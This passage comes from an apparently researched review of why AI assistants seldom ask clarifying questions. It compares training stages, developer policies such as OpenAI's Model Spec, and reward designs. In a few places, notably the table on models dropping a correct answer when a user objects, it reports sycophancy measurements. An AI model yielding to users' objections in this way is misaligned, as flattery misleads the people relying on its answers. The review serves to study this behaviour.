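*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026), a study of advice, comes closest to the complaint. Ariel and Laban wrote 230 messages, some from people who are distressed and also face a practical obstacle, such as a job loss with two months of savings. A reply to one of these fails if little useful remains when the reader ignores the comforting sentences. Another 35 messages come from people who want only support, and a reply to these fails if the model starts solving a problem nobody asked it to solve.

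With the public copies of OLMo 2 7B, comfort displaced practical help in 52.3% of replies to the mixed messages both before and after SFT, but in 13.8% after DPO. Preference tuning therefore pushed the model towards practical answers, consistent with the complaint, but on messages where the person needed practical help. Unsolicited problem-solving also fell over the course of training, mostly at SFT, whereas one would expect it to rise if post-training taught the model to offer solutions to people who only want to talk.

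That last result needs some caution because, with 35 messages, a single reply moves the rate by almost three percentage points. Some of the improvement at SFT may also reflect the base model learning to hold a conversation. Two language models scored the replies, and on another set of replies their agreement with outside human raters was only 0.49 (weighted κ). Post-training doesn't bring every model to the same level. Among 18 finished models that people scored, unsolicited problem-solving ranged from 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 41.9% for Mistral 7B, with DeepSeek-V3 at 22.9%.

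In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the popular explanation that preference tuning causes sycophancy, which is similar to the one offered for missing questions. They ran three benchmarks on every public training stage of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT version's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-tuned version's. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

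For open-ended requests for advice, they also measured "indirectness", the share of replies that avoid direct guidance. It jumped at SFT in all three families. On this measure, too, the largest change came before preference tuning, and it made the models less directive.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured something narrower called the tag effect. This is how much a model's rate of agreement changes when a user states that one of two options is better and adds "right?" instead of asking whether it is better. The table compares results from the three studies.

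| Measure | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects (Yang and colleagues) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Same | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Same | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Tag effect, in percentage points (Parikh) | Olmo 3.1 32B | +9 | +8 | +16 |
| Same | Olmo 3 7B | −1 | −3 | +3 |
| Same | Tülu 3 8B | +3 | +12 | +2 |
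| Comfort in place of practical help (Ariel and Laban) | OLMo 2 7B | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |

Preference tuning made Olmo 3 more likely to abandon a correct answer and made Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 less likely to. The tag effect shows the same split between Olmo and Tülu, although the error margins before and after DPO overlap for both models. Olmo and Tülu both come from the Allen Institute for AI, so preference tuning can have opposite effects even in two recipes from one developer.

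The effect of tuning can also differ between companies, at least on style. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by 12 models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words, and Meta's finished version used none. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, compared with an average of 3.2 in a sample of published human essays. Freeburg concludes that tuning can amplify or remove the same initial habit. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not released base versions of these models, so the amplification is an inference, and the Llama comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning.

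The measured effect of preference tuning also depends on the test. On Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, DPO raised sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B by two to four points, whereas the rate in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* more than doubled. If two tests of one trait can give such different results, a single count of questions wouldn't settle how preference tuning affects question-asking.

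### What a comparison of stages cannot show

Between consecutive copies of a model, the developer usually changes the prompts and the source of the replies as well as the training method. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) therefore calls such comparisons observational and says they don't isolate the effect of any one training objective. Shaikh and colleagues' experiment is stronger in one respect, because they ran the training themselves and could follow the change within the DPO stage.

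A change at the DPO stage may also have little to do with what people prefer. About half of Olmo 3's preference pairs use a heuristic that treats a reply from Qwen3-32B as better than one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), attributes large gains in mathematics and coding to such pairs. If Olmo 3 asked fewer questions after this stage, one possible reason would be that Qwen3-32B asks fewer than Qwen3-0.6B.

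Yang and colleagues point out that much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had already gone through preference tuning. Human preferences may therefore also influence a model before its own preference stage. This weakens any argument that SFT is the original source of the habit, and nobody outside the companies that built the frontier models can trace it further back.

Open pipelines may also lack steps that commercial developers use. Many recent commercial models agree less when the user adds "right?", but Parikh found no such effect at any stage of four open pipelines. *Not X, but When* (2026) reports a similar difference for a stock phrase in Mandarin. Commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, while 12 versions of open models, saved at various training stages, used it at most 1.4 times. A finding about questions in Olmo or Tülu might therefore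 not apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

### The missing count

No study since *Grounding Gaps* appears to have counted questions at each stage of a model's training. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It compared replies from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage and recorded features including stock openings ("That's a great question") and stock closings ("Let me know if you have any questions"). Many of these conventions took shape at SFT. During preference tuning, the two models grew more alike in content, but their openings and closings grew less alike. However, the study had no label for clarifying questions, which are different from closing offers.

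The models for such a study already exist. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public copies from successive training stages of OLMo 2 (in four sizes), Olmo 3, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. Researchers could send each copy the same unclear requests and the same messages about personal problems, then count questions and problem-solving replies separately.

Researchers would need many more requests than most tests use to detect whether question-asking falls after preference tuning. If a model asks a question in response to 2% of requests after SFT and 1% after DPO, a test needs about 2,300 requests per stage to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each version of VagueBench has 250 queries, so a 2% ask rate is only five questions. A fall would be easier to detect in support conversations, where models ask more often. Detecting a fall from 20% to 16% takes about 1,400 turns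 per stage.

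## What else could make assistants answer instead of ask?

In Shaikh and colleagues' test of Mistral, preference tuning added only about a third of the final shortage of follow-up questions, and the rest existed before tuning began. A model could also ask too little because it imitates people who seldom ask, fails to detect missing information, was rewarded in training only for final answers, or has a developer who wants it to answer. Several of these causes could operate at once.

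### Imitating people who give advice

If assistants answer because the replies in their pretraining or SFT text are mostly answers, the shortage of questions should appear in the base model or after SFT, before preference training. Changing the SFT dialogues should also change how often assistants ask questions, even if the preference data stay the same.

People also give advice that nobody requested. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 Americans each held three four-minute conversations with a language model playing someone with a personal or work problem, such as being passed over for a promotion. The researchers classed 22% of the participants' 16,975 messages as "misattuned". That category covers unsolicited advice, dismissing the person's feelings and turning the conversation to oneself, so the share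 for advice alone must be lower. However, the researchers had asked participants to be supportive, and three of the four groups received some coaching after the first conversation. Without those instructions and coaching, people might well give more advice.

The coaching results suggest that giving too much advice and asking too few questions are partly separate habits. Personal feedback from an AI coach reduced advice-giving by 0.57 standard deviations relative to the control group and increased encouragement to elaborate, which mostly means asking questions, by 0.59. Two videos lasting about a minute and a half in total reduced advice by almost as much (0.56) but increased encouragement to elaborate by only 0.20. If these habits are also partly separate in models, a training stage that made them advise less would not necessarily make them ask more.

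Models ask fewer questions than many of the people they might imitate, so imitating conversation doesn't fully explain the shortage. In Shaikh and colleagues' emotional support conversations, for example, the crowdworkers asked more follow-up questions than either GPT-3.5 or Mistral after SFT. But much of the pretraining data is published writing. Someone writing a how-to article can't ask the reader anything, and someone answering a forum post may not expect the poster to return. The example dialogues used in SFT may add to the effect, since UltraChat contained few questions and OpenAI's contractors skipped very unclear requests.

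Training on example dialogues can by itself greatly change how often a model asks questions. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on conversations in which the assistant asks for a number missing from a mathematics problem, mixed with ordinary problems that it solves. The model asked questions on 1.75% of the incomplete problems before this training and 77.7% afterwards, although this step used no preference data. The result does not show that imitation is why commercial assistants ask so few questions.

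Researchers could compare the effects of imitation and preference tuning by fine-tuning two copies of a base model on dialogues that differ only in how often the assistant asks questions, then applying the same preference tuning to both. If the copies still differed afterwards, the example dialogues would have had a lasting effect. If both asked questions equally rarely, preference tuning would be the stronger influence.

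### Failing to notice that something is missing

A model can't ask for missing information if it doesn't detect that anything is missing. If this is the main problem, models should ask less often when the gap is harder to detect. A model that fails to ask should then also fail to identify the gap when someone asks it directly whether anything is missing.

Wang and colleagues built their test from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 mark the key facts in each problem, removed one at random, and had the model smooth the wording to hide the gap. For example, they might remove the April figure from a problem about someone who sold half as many hair clips in May as in April. A harder version adds a plausible but irrelevant detail. They told the tested model to answer if it could and otherwise to ask for what it needed. Another model, which had the complete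 problem, played the user. The table shows the percentage of problems to which each model first responded with a question. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and "RL" means reinforcement learning on similar problems with a simulated user.

| Model | Extra training | Incomplete problems | Incomplete, with a distraction | Complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
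| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | None | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SFT | 77.70 | 69.40 | 6.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | SFT | 70.54 | 44.44 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RL | 91.59 | 88.18 | 7.73 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | RL | 92.54 | 84.22 | 5.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 76.06 | 59.08 | 0.68 |

The results for Qwen3-8B give some support to the idea that noticing the gap matters. Adding distracting detail lowered its ask rate by 17 percentage points, although the detail didn't make a question less useful or more annoying. The most natural explanation is that the detail hid the gap. The larger model also asked far more often than the smaller one under the same instructions. This fits a difference in ability, but it could also reflect a difference in training or instruction-following.

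The smaller model's low rates are partly due to how the researchers chose the problems. They discarded any problem that DeepSeek-V3 solved by asking in more than 12 of 16 attempts, because the gap was too easy to find. They also discarded problems that it usually answered at once or never solved. Models are therefore unusually likely to miss the gaps in the remaining problems, and might more easily notice that a patient had left out an important symptom.

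But Qwen3-8B is also one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested on VagueBench, where it asked about only 1.2–1.6% of unclear requests. The gap in those requests is often obvious, as in "Help me work on this article". A model that can find a well-hidden gap in three out of four mathematics problems shouldn't have trouble noticing that one. The mathematics test also differed in that its instructions told the model to ask, and a guess at the missing number would almost certainly be wrong, whereas a guess about the article could still produce something useful. Those differences affect whether the model acts on a gap it has noticed, so failing to notice gaps is unlikely to be the main reason for the low rate on VagueBench.

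A model may even mention in its reasoning that information is missing and still answer. Wang and colleagues give an example of a reasoning model that identifies the missing condition, speculates about it repeatedly and then gives a wrong answer. They present this as typical of such models but do not count how often it happens. Sadi and colleagues found that models seldom disclosed a gap, but that doesn't show how often models notice one, because a model might notice a gap and not mention it.

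Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, looked for a sign of doubt in the reasoning itself. For each step s, they calculate

uncertainty(s) = −(1/|s|) · Σ log p(z_i)

where |s| is the number of tokens in the step and p(z_i) is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, given everything before it. The value is high when the model found its own words improbable. The researchers took the steps with the highest values from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, had another model insert a question and a simulated user's reply at each of them, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the result.

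High uncertainty is an imperfect sign that a model needs to ask a question. A model may be unsure of a step because the user left something out, but also because the algebra is difficult or several phrasings would work equally well. After the fine-tuning, the smaller model's accuracy on a set of mathematical conversations fell from 15.2% to 9.7%, even though it could now ask the user questions. Accuracy rose to 32.7% only after reinforcement learning rewarded it for reaching the right answer. Poorly placed questions may explain the initial drop, although learning a new format could also have disrupted the model's reasoning.

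A better test would give a model each unclear request in two separate conversations. The model would reply normally in the first and state in the second whether any information needed for a good reply was missing. Researchers could run this on copies of one model from before and after preference tuning. If preference tuning is the cause, the model should identify missing information equally well at both stages but ask about it less often after tuning. Zhang and colleagues' prompt that encouraged questions comes close to this test but isn't enough, because a model told to ask questions may do so without having identified any missing information.

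### Training on checkable answers

In verifiable-reward training, there is usually nobody to answer the model's questions. Suppose a problem lacks a number and the model has a 5% chance of guessing it. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, guessing earns 0.05 on average and asking earns nothing, so training favours even a poor guess over a question. If a simulated user could supply the number and the model then solved the problem 60% of the time, asking would earn 0.6 on average. Most training problems are complete anyway, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do when information is missing.

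This explanation predicts that the ask rate falls during the last stage of training, after preference tuning, and that models trained to reason at length ask less than comparable models that were not. Chen and colleagues call such reasoning models passive solvers and describe their behaviour as "blind self-thinking", meaning that the models keep reasoning when they need information from the user.

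Wang and colleagues compared the same model with and without thinking, and their results give some support to the second prediction. Without extra training, Qwen3-1.7B asked about 24 of the 1,368 incomplete problems when it answered directly and about 9 when it thought first. Both numbers are tiny, so the difference is more informative after SFT, when the model had learned how to ask. On problems with a distraction, it then asked 69.4% of the time without thinking and 44.4% with it. Thinking also made needless questions rarer, so the model seems to have become more inclined to rely on itself in general. Similarly, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their agents asked for fewer clarifications at higher reasoning effort.

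These comparisons don't isolate the effect of verifiable-reward training. Thinking is a setting on a single trained model, so the model had the same training history in both conditions. The thinking mode might discourage questions because of how its developers trained it, or because a long chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent the missing fact. Chen and colleagues' starting model doesn't isolate the effect either, because DeepSeek made it by training a smaller network to imitate the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. If reinforcement learning made R1 less likely to ask questions, the smaller network would have learned that tendency through imitation.

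Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can also teach a model to ask. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, added 0.5 for asking about an incomplete problem, and subtracted 0.5 for asking about a complete one. With thinking on, the ask rate on incomplete problems rose from 0.66% to 92.54%, and the share of cases in which the model reached the right answer rose from almost none to 62%. The model also started asking about complete problems, in 5% of cases. Training nearly eliminated the effect of thinking on how often the model asked, with rates of 88% and 84% in the two modes on problems with a distraction.

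Chen and colleagues' reward makes questions useful only if they lead to a correct answer. It can be written as

reward = S · C · (1 + A · E · H)

Here S is a fixed score, C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and A is 1 if the model asked anything. H is a language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of how helpful the questions were. The efficiency term E is (N − n)/(N − 1), where n is the number of questions asked and N is the limit. With a limit of five, E is 1 for one question, 0.5 for three and 0 for five. A wrong answer earns nothing, so a model that is missing a necessary fact usually earns nothing unless it asks.

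But the formula also rewards the question itself. A correct answer after one very helpful question earns 2S, twice as much as a correct answer without one, so the judge has to recognise needless questions and rate them low. Wang and colleagues also rewarded questions directly. So neither study shows that rewarding correct answers alone would have taught the models to ask. They do show that using a program to check answers doesn't have to discourage questions, as long as some problems are incomplete and someone replies.

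Training on checkable answers may have kept the ask rate low in recent models, but it can't have caused the original shortage of questions, because it came later. Chiu and colleagues and Shaikh and colleagues found that shortage in models from around 2023, and Chen and colleagues say the shift to reasoning models began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Neither study has tested whether a habit learned on mathematics carries over to a message about a lost promotion. Counting questions in the public copies of Olmo 3 from just before and just after its verifiable-reward stage would show whether that stage adds to the effect of DPO.

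### Answering by design

A developer may prefer an assistant that answers. If so, we would expect the assistant to ask rarely where the developer's policy is to answer and often where the policy is to ask.

OpenAI (2025) published such a policy in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Models should weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question, which is the value-of-information rule in words. By default, a model should attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too ambiguous. OpenAI prefers that the model make an assumption the user can correct rather than ask a trivial question.

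Several of OpenAI's examples show where it draws the line.

| Request | What OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card is of little use |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and offer to cover another Rochester |
| The roster of "the Giants" | Ask which team, unless the user's history makes it clear |
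| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medication |
| Translate code and output only the code | Answer without asking which environment will run it |

The last example reflects a separate rule for automated use, where a program rather than a person reads the output. OpenAI encourages clarifying and follow-up questions only in interactive settings. In automated ones, the model should proceed even if the request is somewhat ambiguous, because a question could break software that expects an answer. Models should assume a setting is interactive unless the instructions indicate otherwise, so this rule does not justify asking few questions in an ordinary chat.

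OpenAI also gives the advice on clarifying questions its lowest level of authority, "guideline", which context can override without an explicit instruction. The advice to avoid unnecessary or trivial questions appears in a section with the highest level, "root", although OpenAI calls it only a default. A model trained on both might learn to treat asking a needless question as a more serious fault than failing to ask a useful one.

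On mental health, OpenAI's policy is in line with what critics of assistants want. OpenAI tells models to help users feel heard and explore what they are going through, rather than focus on fixing the problem. In the approved replies, the assistant asks a lonely user what would help most, and asks a user unsure about ending a relationship when things began to change. The second example is consistent with a change OpenAI made in 2025 to how ChatGPT handles personal decisions.

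The examples are less consistent than the principle. The approved reply to someone who may be about to kill themselves offers sympathy and two crisis lines but asks no questions, whereas the therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study would have asked directly about the danger. When a user gets dizzy on standing up, the approved reply describes the usual cause, lists possible triggers and says when to see a doctor, but doesn't ask how often this happens or what medication the person takes. In these cases, a model that answered without asking would be doing what OpenAI wants.

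Design can therefore explain some of the low ask rates on VagueBench. A model that answers "Palo Alto Japanese food" with a list of restaurants and an offer to narrow it down is following OpenAI's default, and the benchmark counts that reply as an answer. But "Help me work on this article" is much less clear than the request for a Valentine's card, for which OpenAI wants a question. GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to only 10.8% of the fully vague queries, which is hard to reconcile with the policy, so design is not the whole explanation.

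OpenAI expects such departures. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of the company's current models. OpenAI says that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that it treats such cases as serious bugs. Preference tuning could be one source of these accidents, but the company doesn't discuss clarifying questions.

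The policy's emphasis has also changed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first version, from 2024, had the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". His *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that by February 2025 OpenAI had put stating assumptions first and asking questions second. Assistants already asked too few questions in 2023, so this change in wording can't have caused the shortage.

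### The update of October 2026 and Anthropic's policy

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of its detailed guidance on style and added a section on how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what someone wants.

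The new section gives models more ways to avoid asking. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, when a user wants a marketing plan for a restaurant group they have discussed before, the model should use what it remembers instead of asking which company they mean. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model compares job offers using a preference for predictable hours that the user mentioned earlier, and it must make that assumption visible so the user can correct it.

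Memory can also give the model a reason to ask. Suppose a user orders pad Thai, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy before it places the order. It would be a mistake to ignore the allergy or to add the note without checking. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz judges the new spec similar to the old one in practice and complains that many of the added examples have obvious answers, which leaves models with little guidance on hard cases. When a model is deciding whether to ask, the hard cases are those where a guess would be tolerable but a question might be better.

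OpenAI's advice to developers leans further towards answering. Its guide to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, notes that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. It should ask only if the scope of the task changes substantially, it can't continue or the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. Developers who adopt these prompts will get fewer questions, whatever habits the model learned in training.

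Anthropic's published documents show a similar tension. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and not to make too many assumptions about what the user really wants. The late 2025 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 tells the model to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for more information, and to avoid asking more than one question in a reply. That prompt applies in Anthropic's own apps but not in the API, which benchmark researchers usually use, so it probably doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked about fewer than 9% of VagueBench queries.

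Design and preference tuning are hard to separate because developers often use tuning to carry out a design decision, as Reflection did when it penalised Beam's needless questions. The Spec's paired examples offer a way to tell whether a model is following a policy or has an unintended habit. A model that has learned OpenAI's policy should ask about the Valentine's card and the Giants but assume New York for Rochester, whereas one with a general reluctance to ask would answer all three without asking. OpenAI released a set of tests based on the Spec in March 2026 and charts its models' compliance by section. Such an average could hide the reluctance, because a model that never asked would still pass every case where OpenAI wants an assumption.

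## Can different rewards or prompts make assistants ask well?

If preference tuning suppresses questions with one set of labels and teaches them with another, the problem is what developers reward, not the algorithm. But a remedy that works doesn't prove what caused the problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, example dialogues and reinforcement learning both taught a small model to ask questions, so the success of either method is weak evidence of why assistants seldom ask them.

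### Telling the model to ask

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In BOLT, rewording the therapist prompt raised the share of GPT-4's turns with a question about experiences from 29.9% to 57.0%, above the 48.9% in the high-quality sessions. The effect on the other models varied. In *Grounding Gaps*, a prompt raised GPT-3.5's follow-up questions from 10.8% of turns to 42.3%, but their timing hardly improved. The human supporters asked follow-up questions in only 27.9% of turns, so at least a third of the prompted model's questions came in turns where the supporter had asked none.

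Tests that include clear requests show the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested their question-encouraging prompt on both complete and vague VagueBench queries. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, ran a similar comparison on PACIFIC, a set of questions, some of them ambiguous, about financial tables and text.

| Test and model | Instruction or method | Asks when unclear | Asks when clear |
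|---|---|---|---|
| VagueBench (intent-vague), Qwen3.5-27B | None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Same | Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 42.8% |
| Same | Extra computation to estimate uncertainty | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| PACIFIC, Qwen2.5-7B | Reason, then choose to ask or answer | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Same | Always ask first | 100% | 100% |

The prompts made the models ask more questions, but not more selectively, and the questions were often poor. One PACIFIC question is about an operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. When the prompted model asked for "more context", the simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. A model that Li and colleagues had trained asked which period the user meant and got the right figure.

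Prompts don't always fail this way. On Wang and colleagues' mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B followed an instruction to ask and seldom asked needlessly. A model can check whether a mathematics problem gives enough numbers to solve it, but a request for a restaurant is never complete in that sense, because the user could always say more. Some of the questions about "complete" VagueBench queries may therefore have been reasonable.

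Zhang and colleagues treat the prompt's effect as evidence that the model's ability to ask was suppressed. To show suppression, they would need to find that an earlier version of the model asked more without being prompted to, but they didn't test one.

### The same algorithm with different labels

Zhang, Knox and Choi changed the labels instead of the prompt. Suppose that ten people send the same question about football, and six mean soccer while four mean the American game. A rater who sees only the first reply may prefer a confident answer about soccer. Double-turn labelling postpones the judgement until each person has replied to the clarifying question and received a final answer. The score of a first reply is

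score = (1/k) · Σ match(final answer to person i, answer person i wanted)

where k is the number of people and a match counts as 1. The direct answer about soccer scores 0.6. "Which kind of football do you mean?" scores 1.0 if the model can then answer both groups correctly. If the model knows nothing about American football, the question also scores 0.6, and the tie goes to the direct answer. The labels therefore favour a question only when the model can make use of the reply.

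The experiment used language models to simulate users, and factual questions for which human annotators had recorded several acceptable answers. Zhang, Knox and Choi first used supervised fine-tuning to teach three small models to ask clarifying questions. They then applied DPO to pairs of these questions, ranked either by an ordinary reward model based on single-turn preferences or by the answers they eventually led to. The table gives the F1 score of the final answers.

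| Labels used for DPO | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Outcome after the user's reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The outcome labels beat the single-turn labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points, a gain that Zhang, Knox and Choi summarise as 4–5%. The candidate questions and the algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the labels. The result shows that a single-turn reward model is bad at distinguishing useful questions from useless ones. It doesn't show that such a reward model scores answers above questions, because every model in this comparison always generates a question.

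A second experiment let the models choose between asking and answering. DPO with double-turn labels raised the ask rate from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. In Shaikh and colleagues' test of Mistral, DPO with ordinary preferences had reduced follow-up questions, so DPO can evidently make models ask more or less. The second experiment did not test single-turn labels, so it doesn't show whether they would push the same models towards answering.

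The models also became better at deciding when to ask, by about 3% according to the paper's summary. That figure reflects whether the model answers directly when the question is clear and its answer would be right. When Zhang, Knox and Choi compared Llama 2's choices with human labels of which questions were ambiguous, the choices matched 53.7% of the time, barely better than asking at random at the same rate (52.1%). A separate model trained only to predict when a question would help matched the labels 59.0% of the time, but its choices led to slightly worse answers, so the best time for a weak model to ask isn't always when the request is ambiguous.

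Some of the gain in F1 may not come from clarification. On unambiguous questions, where there was nothing to clarify, Llama 2 scored 25.4 with a greedy direct answer and 38.3 with the best asking model. That is a bigger improvement than on ambiguous questions (16.8 to 28.2). The simulated user had seen the correct answer, and although Zhang, Knox and Choi removed replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still have hinted at it, which a real user who doesn't know the answer couldn't do.

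*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides a second example. Its method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), starts with Zephyr, the assistant whose training recipe Shaikh and colleagues followed in that test. ACT applies DPO again, but to pairs in which one reply asks a question and the other answers. The preferred reply is the one that matches the action taken at that point in a recorded conversation. The model also writes its own reply, which becomes a rejected example if it takes the wrong action. If the action is right, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply is credited only if the final answer is acceptable.

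Only about 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, so a model that never asks would choose correctly between asking and answering about 84% of the time. Chen, Sun and colleagues therefore also report a macro-F1 score that gives the two equal weight. With 50 training conversations, supervised fine-tuning scored 69.0 and ACT scored 82.2. *Learning to clarify* (Chen and Sun, 2025), a later account for Google, reports that ordinary DPO on the fixed pairs scored 74.8. Comparisons on so little data are fragile. A simpler DPO baseline in the original paper scored only 59.4 with 50 conversations, but with 250 it scored 87.7, slightly above supervised fine-tuning at 86.9.

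Chen and Sun also applied ACT to models without earlier preference tuning. These improved too, but ended up 6.5 points behind Zephyr in choosing the right action. Zephyr's first round of preference tuning therefore didn't prevent it from learning to ask, and may have given it a better starting point. But Zephyr had also received instruction training, and the comparison can't separate the benefits of the two.

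### Rewarding each turn

A reward that arrives only at the end of a conversation doesn't identify which question helped. Zhang and colleagues' DialogGRPO, the method behind the trained model in the VagueBench results, scores each question separately. Before training, another language model that can see the hidden details proposes several questions at each point in a conversation, and the simulated user answers them. This produces a map of possible conversations. The reward for a question is

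reward = V + α · min(n, n_max)

n is the number of hidden items that the question reveals, n_max caps the credit for revealing many at once, and α sets the weight of this immediate gain. V is the lookahead value. To estimate it, the method samples several ways the conversation could continue, takes the coverage of each final answer, subtracts a penalty for each further turn, and averages the results. A question that reveals nothing gets the average lookahead value of the alternatives minus the penalty for a turn.

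In the "Palo Alto Japanese food" example, asking "What is the occasion, and what is your budget?" could reveal two hidden details at once, while "Do you like sushi?" would reveal none, because the user's hidden details don't mention sushi. The method compares the rewards of the questions available at the same point and trains the model to imitate the better ones more strongly. It needs no simulated user while it updates the model, because the map already contains all the replies.

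This training produced the ask rates of 88–91% on vague queries and 5% on complete ones. On intent-vague queries, the trained model also recovered 0.76 of an item per turn, compared with 0.22 for the prompted model. When Zhang and colleagues removed the lookahead value, the number of items per turn hardly changed, but answer coverage fell by 0.06 to 0.07 because the model got less of the information that the final answer needed.

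The model could learn to ask often and selectively without reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also used the reward to select the best conversations from the map, then trained a model on them with supervised fine-tuning. That model asked on 82.0% and 85.6% of the vague queries and 6.4% of the complete ones. Imitation alone therefore produced more than nine tenths of the increase in asking.

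The habit of asking carried over only partly to other material. On ambiguous factual questions from another dataset, AmbigQA, the trained model asked 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. A Gemma model trained the same way reached 34.4%. VagueBench's training and test queries come from the same assistant and had words removed by the same process, so the models may have learned in part to recognise requests that look shortened.

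### What should earn the reward?

Other researchers have tried different rewards. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a model on its own best questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewarded replies for their effect on the rest of a conversation. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduced a benchmark called AskBench and a training method based on it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a model that questions users about software bugs before a separate agent tries to fix them. Li and colleagues call their method CIGAsk.

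| Method | What earns credit | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | Questions whose answers make an ideal reply more probable | Everyday requests from invented people |
| ACT | The right choice between asking and answering, followed by an acceptable result | Tables, passages and database queries |
| CollabLLM | A good result, a short conversation and high engagement | Documents, code and mathematics |
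| AskBench | Questions that cover a list of missing facts, then a correct answer | Mathematics and medical exam questions |
| CLARITI | Questions that are new, specific, answerable and relevant to the fix | Software bug reports |
| CIGAsk | A correct answer, informative replies and asking when the request is ambiguous | Tables, passages and factual questions |

CollabLLM gives the most direct test of the argument about short horizons. Wu and colleagues score a conversation by the quality of the result, minus a penalty for length, plus a language model's rating of how engaging it was. They average this score over simulated continuations of up to w further turns. Setting w to zero keeps the same components but scores only the immediate reply. On document writing, rewards that included future turns produced better documents and more interactive conversations than the immediate ones, and a longer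 window generally helped. Wu and colleagues don't report how often each version asked a question, so this experiment supports the claim that short-horizon rewards make models worse collaborators, but not specifically that they suppress questions.

A longer horizon alone may not be enough. Li and colleagues used PACIFIC to test whether rewarding only correct final answers would teach a model to ask questions. Their model could question a simulated user before answering, so its reward reflected any benefit from asking. They then added two other rewards, separately and together.

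| Rewards used | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | F1 of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Plus credit for informative replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Plus a bonus for asking when ambiguous | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both additions | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The credit for informative replies is

log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

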